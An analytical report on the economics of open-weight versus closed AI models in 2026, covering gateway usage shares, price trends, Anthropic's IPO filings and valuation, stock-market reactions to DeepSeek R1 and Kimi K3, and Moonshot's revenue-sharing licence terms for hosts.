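Four months is a long delay for these customers. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks. If use keeps declining at that rate, a model retains about an eighth of its traffic after four months. By the time an open model matches a closed one, most of the closed model's customers have moved to a newer model, often from the same developer.

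Closed models' lead over open-weight models is still shrinking by some measures. Tunguz's *model release exhaustion* reports that the best open-weight model reached 80% of the leading closed model's score in May 2026, up from 48% a year earlier. Tunguz also expects each new closed model to win over fewer customers than the last, because existing models are good enough for most jobs. GPT-6 Astra's first weeks are an early counterexample to that prediction.

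### Cheap models for easy work

Few large customers use one model for everything. On Vercel's gateway in April, teams that sent more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models. Software called a router picks a model for each request or kind of job. For example, a cheap model might work out what the user wants before a strong one does the difficult reasoning.

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, sends easy tasks to GLM-5.2 and hard ones to a Claude model. The law firm with the 7,500-word contract could do the same, using an open model to sort thousands of old contracts by type and date, and Claude to look for a clause that could cost a client millions. The sorting would use far more tokens, but most of the bill would come from Claude.

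Vercel thinks that customers spend more per token when a wrong answer costs them more. Personal assistants fit this explanation, as they accounted for 40% of April's tokens but only 20% of spending. Back-office agents, which handle work such as finance and legal tasks, did not fit in April. Their mistakes can be very expensive, but they accounted for 15% of tokens and only 6% of spending. By June, they accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending. Such a large change in two months suggests that a few big customers, or a change in how Vercel sorts its traffic, can shift the figures for a single kind of work.

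Coding is a firmer example because it is the gateway's largest use. In July, DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of coding spending. Coding teams could often have moved all their work to DeepSeek, and many moved the routine parts.

The cost of running an open model doesn't explain why these customers kept paying Anthropic, since they could have bought one through the same gateway without running it themselves. They must have had another reason to choose Claude, most likely that they expected better answers. This supports Amodei's point about judging competitors by their quality, but not his point that open models are hard to run.

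### Contracts, habit and Chinese models

Outside the gateways, contracts probably limit switching more than technology does. Tunguz expects large companies to concentrate their spending on one or two suppliers, as they did with cloud computing, and to keep using whichever model first does a valuable job well. He sees start-ups, including those he has invested in, choosing small, fine-tuned or open models by default. If he is right, large companies will be late to spend on open-weight models, perhaps starting as their contracts come up for renewal.

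Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, but American export controls forced it offline from 12 June until the end of the month. When it came back in July, its daily traffic on Vercel's gateway quickly returned to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it had never used it before. Vercel takes this as a sign that nothing keeps customers with a particular model. The evidence is weak, because the first users had the model for only four days and hadn't had time to build much around it.

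Nearly all the open-weight models that have gained share are Chinese, which deters some customers. All four developers in Vercel's open-weight count are based in China. An American host can keep a customer's documents out of China, but it can't reassure customers who fear that the developer trained the model to behave differently on certain subjects.

Gateways now offer customers some reassurance about who reads those documents. In November, Vercel (2026) introduced audits to catch hosts that read customers' prompts when they shouldn't, and a filter that lets customers exclude hosts by the country where they are headquartered. Customers can therefore use a Chinese model without sending their prompts to a host headquartered in China.

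Many businesses seem comfortable using Chinese open-weight models. Databricks, an American data company that runs a gateway for thousands of businesses, publishes an index of the models they use. The open-weight developers large enough to be listed separately are the Chinese companies Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu), DeepSeek and Moonshot, while American models such as Llama and gpt-oss fall under "other". Businesses that refuse to use any Chinese models have had fewer good open ones to choose from, though Meta, Mistral and Amazon all released large models between October and December.

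### Lost sales or new work?

A closed developer loses revenue to an open model only if the customer would otherwise have bought the tokens from that developer. For every $100 that Vercel's customers spent in August, $86 went to closed models and $14 to open ones. If customers had bought the open-model tokens from closed developers at the average closed price, they would have paid $109 for them, more than doubling closed developers' revenue. At a price as low as GPT-5-Nano's, the same tokens would have brought closed developers only about $12. If customers had gone without those tokens, closed developers would have gained nothing.

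The $109 far overstates lost sales, because people use much more AI when it is cheap. A company that has DeepSeek check every customer email for a few dollars a day might not use AI for this at all at Claude's prices. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November, while spending grew 8.4-fold, because the average price per token fell by 84%. Customers would almost certainly not have bought 52 times as many tokens at January's prices.

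Even a little real switching would matter, though. If one in ten open-model tokens replaced an average closed-model token, closed developers missed out on about $11 for every $86 they earned.

Spending on closed models has kept growing. In July, total spending on Vercel's gateway rose 37%, so spending on closed models rose about 30% even though their share fell. Spending on Anthropic's models rose about 46%. On OpenRouter, total spending had grown 8.4-fold since January, and closed models made up nearly three quarters of the new total, so spending on them must have grown at least sixfold. Some of this growth came from customers who had previously bought elsewhere. The growth rules out a collapse in closed developers' sales, but those sales might have grown faster without open competitors.

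Spending on closed models through Vercel's gateway may have fallen in August. Vercel (2026) reported that open-weight models had processed the majority of tokens and that the average price per token had fallen by 23.2%. The closed share of spending also fell, from 91.4% to 86%. Given both declines, spending on closed models fell unless the gateway's total traffic grew by more than about 38%. Traffic had grown by 59% in July, so a fall is possible but far from certain.

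Google is the closed developer that most clearly lost usage to an open one. Its share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24% to 10.7% between June and July. Total traffic grew, but Google still ran about 29% fewer tokens. Most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants, where Google's share fell by more than half and DeepSeek's more than tripled. Google had been selling cheap tokens there from its Flash models, but DeepSeek's cost less.

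Vercel argues that DeepSeek and Anthropic's Opus "were never competing". That is believable for V4 Flash, whose users mostly want a cheap model. But Vercel itself describes K3 and GLM-5.2 as the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work from closed developers. It also calls demand for K3 "new rather than diverted", but its evidence is that Moonshot's older models lost little traffic when K3 arrived. K3's users may well have come from Claude or GPT.

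Anthropic received at least 61% of the gateway's spending every month from December to August, including when GLM-5.2 and K3 launched, which suggests that few customers left Claude altogether. But customers looked for savings among Anthropic's models. Fable 5's share of all spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and nine in ten of the teams that had been using it cut back. More of those teams moved to Anthropic's newer Opus 5 than to any other model, so Anthropic kept much of their work, but at about half the price per token.

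## Have open-weight releases lowered closed developers' prices, margins and valuations?

Open-weight models can cost a closed developer money even when its customers stay, much as the move from Fable 5 to Opus 5 cost Anthropic money. A developer that cuts prices to keep its customers earns less from all of them, but a gateway's token counts show hardly any switching.

### Limiting prices without winning customers

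Patience argues that open-weight models reduce everyone else's margins and "don't need to win market share to set the price".

Suppose a closed developer has ten customers. Each buys a billion tokens a month at $15 per million, and serving them costs the developer $6 per million. Then hosts start selling a good open model for $5 per million. Nine of the customers would pay up to $7 per million more for the closed model than for the open one, because its answers are better and switching is inconvenient. The tenth would pay only $3 more.

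| Developer's price per million | Customers kept | Monthly revenue | Left after serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15, before the open model | 10 | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| $15, after it | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $12 | 9 | $108,000 | $54,000 |
| $8 | 10 | $80,000 | $20,000 |

The developer does best by charging $12 and letting the tenth customer leave. The open model then gets about 4% of all spending, but the developer loses $36,000 a month. Three quarters of that loss comes from the nine customers who stayed.

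For open-weight releases to push down a closed developer's prices, the developer has to believe that customers would otherwise leave. In June 2026, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" (Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares the situation to a contestable market, in which even a monopolist keeps prices down because a competitor could easily enter. Alderson admits that the theory assumes newcomers have almost no sunk costs, while training a frontier model is extremely expensive. But a host that downloads published weights doesn't pay for the training, so the theory fits hosts better than it fits developers.

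Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* uses the same idea to propose that medium-sized countries jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. The aim is to keep AI development competitive rather than to overtake the leading developers.

A second-best model limits prices only for customers who would accept it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes coding agents as the first large market where people keep paying a substantial premium for better agents, and predicts that developers' API businesses will decline. If both claims are right, open models hold down the price of ordinary API use much more than the price of the best coding tools.

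### Price records from 2020 to 2026

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, looked for the effect of competition in developers' prices. Du compiled 62 prices from seven developers, starting with OpenAI's GPT-3 at $60 per million input tokens in June 2020. By February 2025, Google was charging $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a better model. Du also used OpenRouter's prices for 318 models on one day in March 2026 and Epoch AI's records of training costs.

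Du sorted the models into three groups by price and estimated how fast prices fell in each. Prices halved every 1.1 years among models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years among those that cost between $0.50 and $5. Above $5, a steady decline explained only 3% of the variation.

Grouping models by price makes these results hard to interpret, because a model that gets much cheaper moves into another group. Du's example of a decline in the middle group starts with GPT-4 at $30, which belongs in the top group by Du's definition.

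Du used a Chow test to find when prices began to fall faster. The test checks whether separate trends before and after a given date fit the data much better than a single trend. The best-fitting date was 1 May 2024. That month, DeepSeek released its open-weight V2 at $0.14, and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's price. In July, OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini at $0.15, nearly the same price as V2. Du concludes that competition, including a price war that DeepSeek started, had replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices.

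GPT-4o-mini's price looks like a response to DeepSeek. But the test can't separate the effect of DeepSeek's V2 from that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, because both came out in the same month, and OpenAI must have been building GPT-4o long before V2 appeared. The test is also weaker than it looks, because only 16 of the prices date from before the break and Du chose the break date that gave the strongest result.

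DeepSeek's R1 is a clearer case. It launched at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for its reasoning model, o1. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected OpenAI's market power, since DeepSeek couldn't have sold R1 so cheaply if reasoning were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's published costs support this. But by the second quarter of 2025, R1 had not forced closed developers to come close to its price. Du puts the price of reasoning models that quarter at $10, a third less than o1 had cost but still eighteen times R1's price.

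Du also estimates that cheaper hardware contributed almost nothing to the long decline, and attributes nearly all of it to better software and model design. But the share attributed to software and design is whatever remains after Du accounts for the other causes. Because the data cover prices, not sellers' costs, that remainder could also include profit that sellers gave up. The study is therefore some evidence against cheaper chips as the main cause, but it can't separate the effects of efficiency from those of competition.

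It also cannot separate open competitors from closed ones. By Du's count, OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%, a gain less than half the size of OpenAI's loss.

### How quickly a model loses its value

A model can lose value even if its price never changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures this loss using weekly sales on OpenRouter, reconstructed mostly from 437 archived copies of its web pages, and prices and benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

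The study tracked each version's share of all revenue for a year, starting in its fourth week because customers take a while to adopt a new model. The median frontier version lost half of its starting share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% of that share left.

Newer models from other developers accounted for about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none. Developers rarely change the price of a model already on sale, and closed models' list prices changed in fewer than 5% of the months Zhang and colleagues observed. But the price of a given level of quality fell by about 70% a year, because new models offered better value than old ones. Looking only for price cuts on existing models would therefore miss most of the competition. A cheap new open model would probably count in this study as a newer rival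 rather than as price competition.

The four-fifths figure includes both open and closed rivals. In the study's demand model, a version loses share faster when customers care more about quality and when competitors improve faster, with each competitor weighted by its market share. Open models receive about a quarter of spending on OpenRouter, so by this reasoning they would account for less than half of the loss unless they improved much faster than closed ones.

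How quickly a frontier model loses share also depends on the task. Its share of tokens halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. Translators apparently gain little from the newest model, so an adequate open model should hold prices down more in translation than in programming.

Even so, old models can keep earning money. The market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so revenue from the median model still on sale at the end of that year had fallen by only 8%. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

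### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. A week later it added third-quarter results, which Rijo (2026) details in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The next table compares three quarters of 2026. The revenue, the third-quarter compute expense and the last two ratios come from Sacra. The compute expenses for the first two quarters are estimates based on those ratios and the first-half total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

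| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | about $3.4bn | about $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue divided by that expense | about 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.67bn | +$0.97bn | –$0.57bn |

The ratio worsened in the third quarter but was still better than in the first. The expense covers more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio isn't a profit margin on serving.

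Anthropic estimates that lower prices cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which it attributes to "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That fits the finding that developers compete mainly through new models. But the company mostly blames its operating loss on $5.0 billion of computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. It also had $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

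The $600 million accounts for only about a sixth of the fall in Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute expense, from 2.08 to 1.72. If Anthropic had sold the same tokens without the price reductions, the ratio would have been 1.78. The short-term contracts could account for the rest of the fall if they cost about 40% more than long-term ones, assuming that Anthropic had few of them in the second quarter.

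The $600 million is large compared with Anthropic's profit, though. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and donations, fell from 19% to 15%. With an extra $600 million in revenue and the same costs, the margin would have been about 18%. The price reductions matter more on this measure because Anthropic's other costs grew more slowly than its revenue, which offset much of the extra spending on compute. The true effect is probably smaller, since lower prices must have encouraged some of the additional use.

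More of the price pressure may appear in the fourth quarter. *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026), a Tencent News article, reports that Opus 5.5, which costs 20% less than its predecessor, was still new on 8 October. It also reports that the average price businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68. Some of that fall may come from customers choosing cheaper models.

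Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that many of its large customers aren't bound by long-term contracts, so they can use a competing offer to ask for better terms. It also warns that tighter Western regulation could help competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). These competitors would presumably include Chinese developers, which publish most of the strongest open models.

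### Moonshot, OpenAI or lower costs?

Anthropic's accounts don't show which competitors made it lower its prices, but OpenAI is at least as likely a cause as Moonshot. OpenAI released several GPT-6 models in September. In the week of 7 September, developers on OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years, according to the Tencent News article. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth on its models. He writes that customers disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that business is seasonally weak in those months.

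Some customers leave for reasons other than price. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra.

Cheap alternatives to Claude would exist even without open weights. When K3 came out in July, running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $3,753 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,437 with K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that it cost $640 with Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker closed model from xAI.

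List prices offer a little evidence that open models matter too. The open model K3 roughly matched Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's index, but no open model had caught up with Fable 5. Anthropic has since cut the output price of its Opus line from $25 to $20 per million tokens, while Fable still costs $50. However, OpenAI competes with both lines, so it could also have caused the Opus cut.

Open models limit Anthropic's prices only loosely, if at all. Moonshot cut its list price by a third between K3 and K3.1 Pro, while Anthropic cut the price of Opus by a fifth between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. Moonshot's price therefore fell from 60% of Opus's to 50%. Anthropic could hardly have let this relative gap widen if most of its customers were about to leave for Moonshot.

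Lower serving costs could also explain the Opus cut, but Anthropic doesn't publish what each model costs to serve, so outsiders can't check this.

As of September, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and the company was paying extra for computing power at short notice. A seller with growing demand and too little capacity would normally raise its prices. Anthropic lowered its prices, which suggests that it faced real competition or that its new models were considerably cheaper to run.

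### What investors paid for Anthropic

Investors have not lowered their valuation of Anthropic since K3 appeared. In May 2026, two months before K3, they valued the company at $965 billion. On 17 November, Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold them for $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

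Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, on a day when worries about AI had pushed American share indexes to their lowest in seven months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In May, it was valued at about 21 times annualized second-quarter revenue. So investors paid about as much for each dollar of sales after K3 as before it, even though growth had slowed. The multiple might have been higher without open competitors, but nobody can observe that.

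Anthropic's spending plans make it vulnerable if investors change their minds. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If open models forced Anthropic to cut its prices sharply, it would still have to pay for the computing.

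### Share prices after R1 and K3

Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, compared how markets reacted to DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3, measuring the change in closing prices between two dates for each model. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly after early usage data and outside analyses had circulated, so he used 24 and 27 January. Markets reacted to K3 almost immediately, and he used 15 and 17 July 2026.

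| | R1, January 2025 | K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | –1.5% | –1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | –3.0% | –3.1% |
| Nvidia | –17.0% | –4.6% |
| Alphabet | –4.2% | –6.5% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | –1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | –5.0% |
| Z.ai | – | –35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | –17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | –0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | –1.3% |

The releases of R1 and K3 coincided with almost identical falls in the main American indexes, but different companies suffered. Taboga thinks investors took R1's low cost as a sign that AI companies might need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell most. With K3, which was not especially cheap, the news was that one more company could supply a model near the frontier.

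The fear about chips has not come true so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

These figures are weak evidence of what the releases caused, as Taboga stresses. Both periods were in an earnings season. In July, investors were also reassessing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so their figures come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Anthropic's futures fell by less than the Nasdaq 100, so there is no sign that K3 hurt Anthropic in particular.

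Another limitation is that the July figures measure investors' reaction to a strong new model that they expected to be open, rather than to published weights. Moonshot had announced K3 and promised to release the weights, but did not publish them until 27 July.

Supply problems may have limited K3's effect on closed developers at first. Within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them, and a competitor that turns customers away puts little pressure on prices. This supports the serving-cost argument, but only for the short period before the weights came out and other hosts could sell K3. Anthropic also released Opus 5 a few days after K3, and it overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index.

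Z.ai's and MiniMax's shares fell too far for the general market to explain. Before K3, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only open one that could take images and video as input. K3 threatened both positions. It did not undercut Z.ai on price, since running it through Artificial Analysis's tests cost 3.4 times as much as running Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Investors probably worried that customers who wanted the best open model would now choose Moonshot's K3. Moonshot was reportedly planning its own Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

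Z.ai's customers can leave more easily than Anthropic's. Many already buy GLM through a host or gateway that also sells K3. Anthropic's customers often buy a complete product, such as Claude Code, with support and contractual guarantees. Taboga argues that publishing a model's weights gives competitors none of these. He also notes that some customers leave anyway when the savings are large enough. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

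Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open-weight models, but Alibaba's and Tencent's shares barely fell in July and Xiaomi's rose by 3.9%. These companies earn most of their money from other businesses, such as online shopping, games and phones. Z.ai and MiniMax depend much more on selling their models, so they are more exposed than the conglomerates or Anthropic when another developer publishes a better model.

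## How do developers that publish their weights earn money?

Moonshot earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models through its API, and every host of its K3 model also sells access to K3. If serving the models were so hard that these hosts took little of its business, Moonshot could publish its weights on generous terms and ignore the hosts. It did roughly that in 2025, but in 2026 it started asking hosts for a share of their revenue.

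### The licences of K2 and K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with software. The one added condition, which Willison quotes, required makers of products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The licence did not require hosts to pay Moonshot. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock began selling a later version, K2 Thinking, in December 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). It added K2.5 two months later, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026).

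K3's licence keeps the rule about the name and adds a condition for companies that sell access to models ("Model as a Service" businesses). If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially. Under the licence text published with the weights, all of the company's revenue counts toward the limit, so Amazon would exceed it even without any sales from K3. The condition also covers modified versions, so a host can't avoid it by training K3 further.

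| Who uses K3 | Agreement needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A law firm that runs K3 for its own staff | No | Internal use is exempt |
| A company that sells legal software with K3 built in | No | It sells a product, not access to the model |
| A gateway that passes requests to hosts | No | It only relays requests |
| A new host with revenue of $5 million a year | No | It is below the limit |
| Amazon, selling K3 through Bedrock | Yes | It sells access and is far above the limit |

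The technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The clause therefore applies to nearly all of Moonshot's serious competitors in selling K3, but not to most of its potential customers.

Moonshot may have trouble enforcing the clause against a host that refuses to sign. The licence depends on copyright, and RedMonk notes that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. But large hosts have other reasons to cooperate. Moonshot lets hosts try its models before release, and a host that ignored the licence could hardly expect early access to the next model.

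### How the talks with American clouds ended

In August 2026, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over terms for hosting K3, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Outlook Business, summarising the report, wrote that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3 and had offered similar terms to other major customers. Moonshot had already signed agreements with smaller cloud platforms.

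The two sides had not yet agreed on how to split the revenue, who could see customers' data, or how to audit the number of tokens. The audit problem is specific to open weights. Moonshot counts every token when it runs K3 itself, but when Amazon runs a copy, Moonshot has to rely on Amazon's count or get access to Amazon's records.

On 21 September, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Amazon was selling Moonshot's K3 through Bedrock and that revenue sharing had begun. Amazon's payments depend on how much customers use the model. Alibaba's cloud business had made a similar deal. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* gave the same account that day. Neither article gave the percentage, so Amazon may have bargained Moonshot down from 30%, and neither reported a signed deal with Microsoft or Google.

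By 30 July, three days after Moonshot published the weights, Microsoft's customers could already buy K3 from Fireworks AI on Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). If Fireworks runs K3 and Microsoft only passes requests along, Fireworks, not Microsoft, needs the agreement.

Agreements can also restrict what a host's customers do. Databricks, which charges Moonshot's list price, bars its customers from using Kimi models or their output to build competing models. K3's public licence has no such ban, so a company that downloads the model has more freedom than one that uses it through Databricks.

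Charging hosts makes it easier for the American government to restrict Moonshot's business. Interconnected explains that hosts previously didn't need to deal with Moonshot. It cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of downloaded weights alone. A contract that pays Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction, which the government can block. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse the company of using Anthropic's technology and obtaining Nvidia chips illegally, which Moonshot denies.

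### What a 30% share would be worth

If a law firm buys a six-cent contract summary from a host that pays Moonshot 30% of the price, Moonshot receives 1.8 cents without supplying any chips.

The payment also makes it harder for hosts to undercut Moonshot. If Moonshot and the best host can each serve a million output tokens for $7, competition without a licence fee would push the price towards $7 and leave Moonshot with almost no margin. A host that pays 30% keeps only 70 cents of each dollar, so it has to charge $10 to cover its costs. Moonshot can then charge nearly $10 and earn a margin of almost 30%, without having to serve the model more efficiently than the host.

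Hosts with revenue below the limit of $20 million a year pay nothing and can still undercut their competitors. But a small host that wins many customers will soon exceed that limit and need an agreement too.

A 30% charge would be heavy for hosts. For a host that sells K3 at list price and rents GB200s at the retail rate, it would cut the margin on a typical coding request from 64% to 34% with full machines, and from 29% to slightly below zero with half-full machines. Amazon pays less for its chips, but it still had good reason to bargain over the charge.

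Whether hosting leaves Moonshot better off depends on how many of the hosts' sales it would otherwise have made itself. For each dollar that hosts earn from K3,

Moonshot's gain = *s* − *D* × *m*

where *s* is the share that hosts pay, *D* is the fraction of their sales that Moonshot would have made without them, and *m* is the margin it would have earned on those sales. If *s* is 30% and *m* is 64%, Moonshot gains as long as *D* is below 47%. If Moonshot has idle machines that it has already paid for, another sale costs it almost nothing, so *m* is close to 100% and *D* has to be below 30%. And if Moonshot's machines are full and it can't get more, *D* is close to zero and nearly the whole payment is a gain.

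### A developer short of chips

Moonshot has been close to that last case for much of 2026. After it released K2.5, it had to tighten customers' tokens-per-minute limits. Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in advance for priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). In July, Moonshot stopped taking new paying consumers two days after it launched K3, TechNode (2026) reported. In November, its API was still less reliable than most hosts'.

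Scarce hardware held back Moonshot, the developer of K3, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The serving-cost argument assumes that scarce hardware holds back the hosts instead, but American hosts can buy chips that Moonshot can't. Publishing the weights let those hosts run K3 on their chips, and the new licence lets Moonshot collect some of the proceeds.

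Publishing K3's weights limited what Moonshot could charge. The only seller of a product in short supply can raise the price until demand falls to what it can supply. Moonshot could not do this once other hosts were selling K3 for $15 per million output tokens or less, so it may have lost money to them even while all its own machines were busy.

### Moonshot's revenue since K2.5

Moonshot's revenue has grown very quickly since it began publishing stronger models. The table combines figures from CnTechPost, TechNode and two Chinese reports: *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, and *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026).

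| 2026 | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation in the latest funding round | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, after K2.5 | just over $100 million | $18 billion | about 180 |
| June | just over $300 million | $20 billion | about 67 |
| August, after K3 | just over $1 billion | $50 billion | about 50 |

Annual recurring revenue is a projection. Patience says it is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and warns that AI companies don't all calculate it the same way. By that method, Moonshot's $1 billion means roughly $83 million in August, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. Moonshot gave the figure to investors while raising money, so it had an incentive to make it look good.

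API sales made up more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue by June, according to its head of business sales, Huang Zhenxin, whom 李 quotes. Hosts can take these sales more easily than any other part of the business. Yet in August, when more than a dozen companies were probably selling K3, Moonshot's revenue was running at more than three times the June rate. Moonshot had not yet signed with Amazon, so little of the growth can have come from the large American clouds. 杨 attributes the growth to K3 and reports that demand was rising for both subscriptions and the models that Moonshot runs itself.

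The growth shows that a developer can publish its best model and still sell a great deal of access to it, but it can't show what Moonshot would have earned by keeping K3 closed. Moonshot has tried a closed model once, with the first Kimi. Interconnected recounts that so few people used it that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. The first Kimi was much weaker than K3, so its failure is only modest evidence that openness brings in customers.

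### How much is a delay worth?

Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, which made it the only seller for 11 days. A rough calculation shows what such a head start could be worth. Models on Vercel's gateway lose half their use every six weeks. If use is highest on the first day and falls steadily at that rate, the share of all the use a model will ever get that falls within the first *t* days is

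1 − 2^(−*t*/42)

| Time until the developer publishes the weights | Share of lifetime use before then |
|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 17% |
| 3 weeks (roughly Mistral Large 4) | 29% |
| 96 days (Llama 3.1) | 80% |

The real shares are probably smaller for short delays, because customers take a few weeks to adopt a new model. Moonshot also couldn't accept new subscribers for most of its 11-day head start. A head start is worth much more to a developer with spare capacity.

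Meta has waited longer and longer to publish weights after announcing a model. RedMonk finds that it published Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, waited 96 days with Llama 3.1, and never published a later model called Behemoth. After three months, most customers who wanted the newest model have switched to a newer one, so a developer loses few sales by publishing the old model. It also gets much less attention.

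Delaying the release of weights by a week or two makes commercial sense only if hosts can start serving a new model quickly. If they needed months, the developer could publish the weights at once and still be the only company selling access to the model during that time. But a developer can have other reasons to wait. Mistral, for example, tested and improved Large 4 before releasing it.

### Giving away the second-best model

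OpenAI publishes gpt-oss but keeps its flagship models closed. Hosting companies can sell access to the larger gpt-oss model for cents per task without taking many sales from GPT-6 Astra, because customers who pay for Astra want much better answers. gpt-oss mostly competes with OpenAI's cheaper models and other companies' open ones.

Meta similarly keeps Muse Wonder closed and publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that the open model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Mac Studios, Apple desktop computers that an individual could buy. The cost of serving the model would therefore give Meta very little protection from others who run it.

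Alibaba sets its licence terms partly by model size. RedMonk reports that it published the smaller version of Qwen 3.8-Max, with 27 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache licence. The larger version, with 2.4 trillion parameters, has a licence that restricts commercial use. Alibaba has also tried offering the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud, according to Interconnected.

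These choices seem inconsistent with the serving-cost argument. Alibaba lets anyone sell its 27-billion-parameter model, even though the model runs on a single good chip and serving costs therefore barely protect it. Its 2.4-trillion-parameter model is among the hardest to serve, so if that difficulty were enough protection, Alibaba could have released it on the same terms. Moonshot similarly tightened its terms when it moved from K2 to the larger K3. Both companies place legal restrictions on the models that are hardest to run, presumably because those models are also worth the most.

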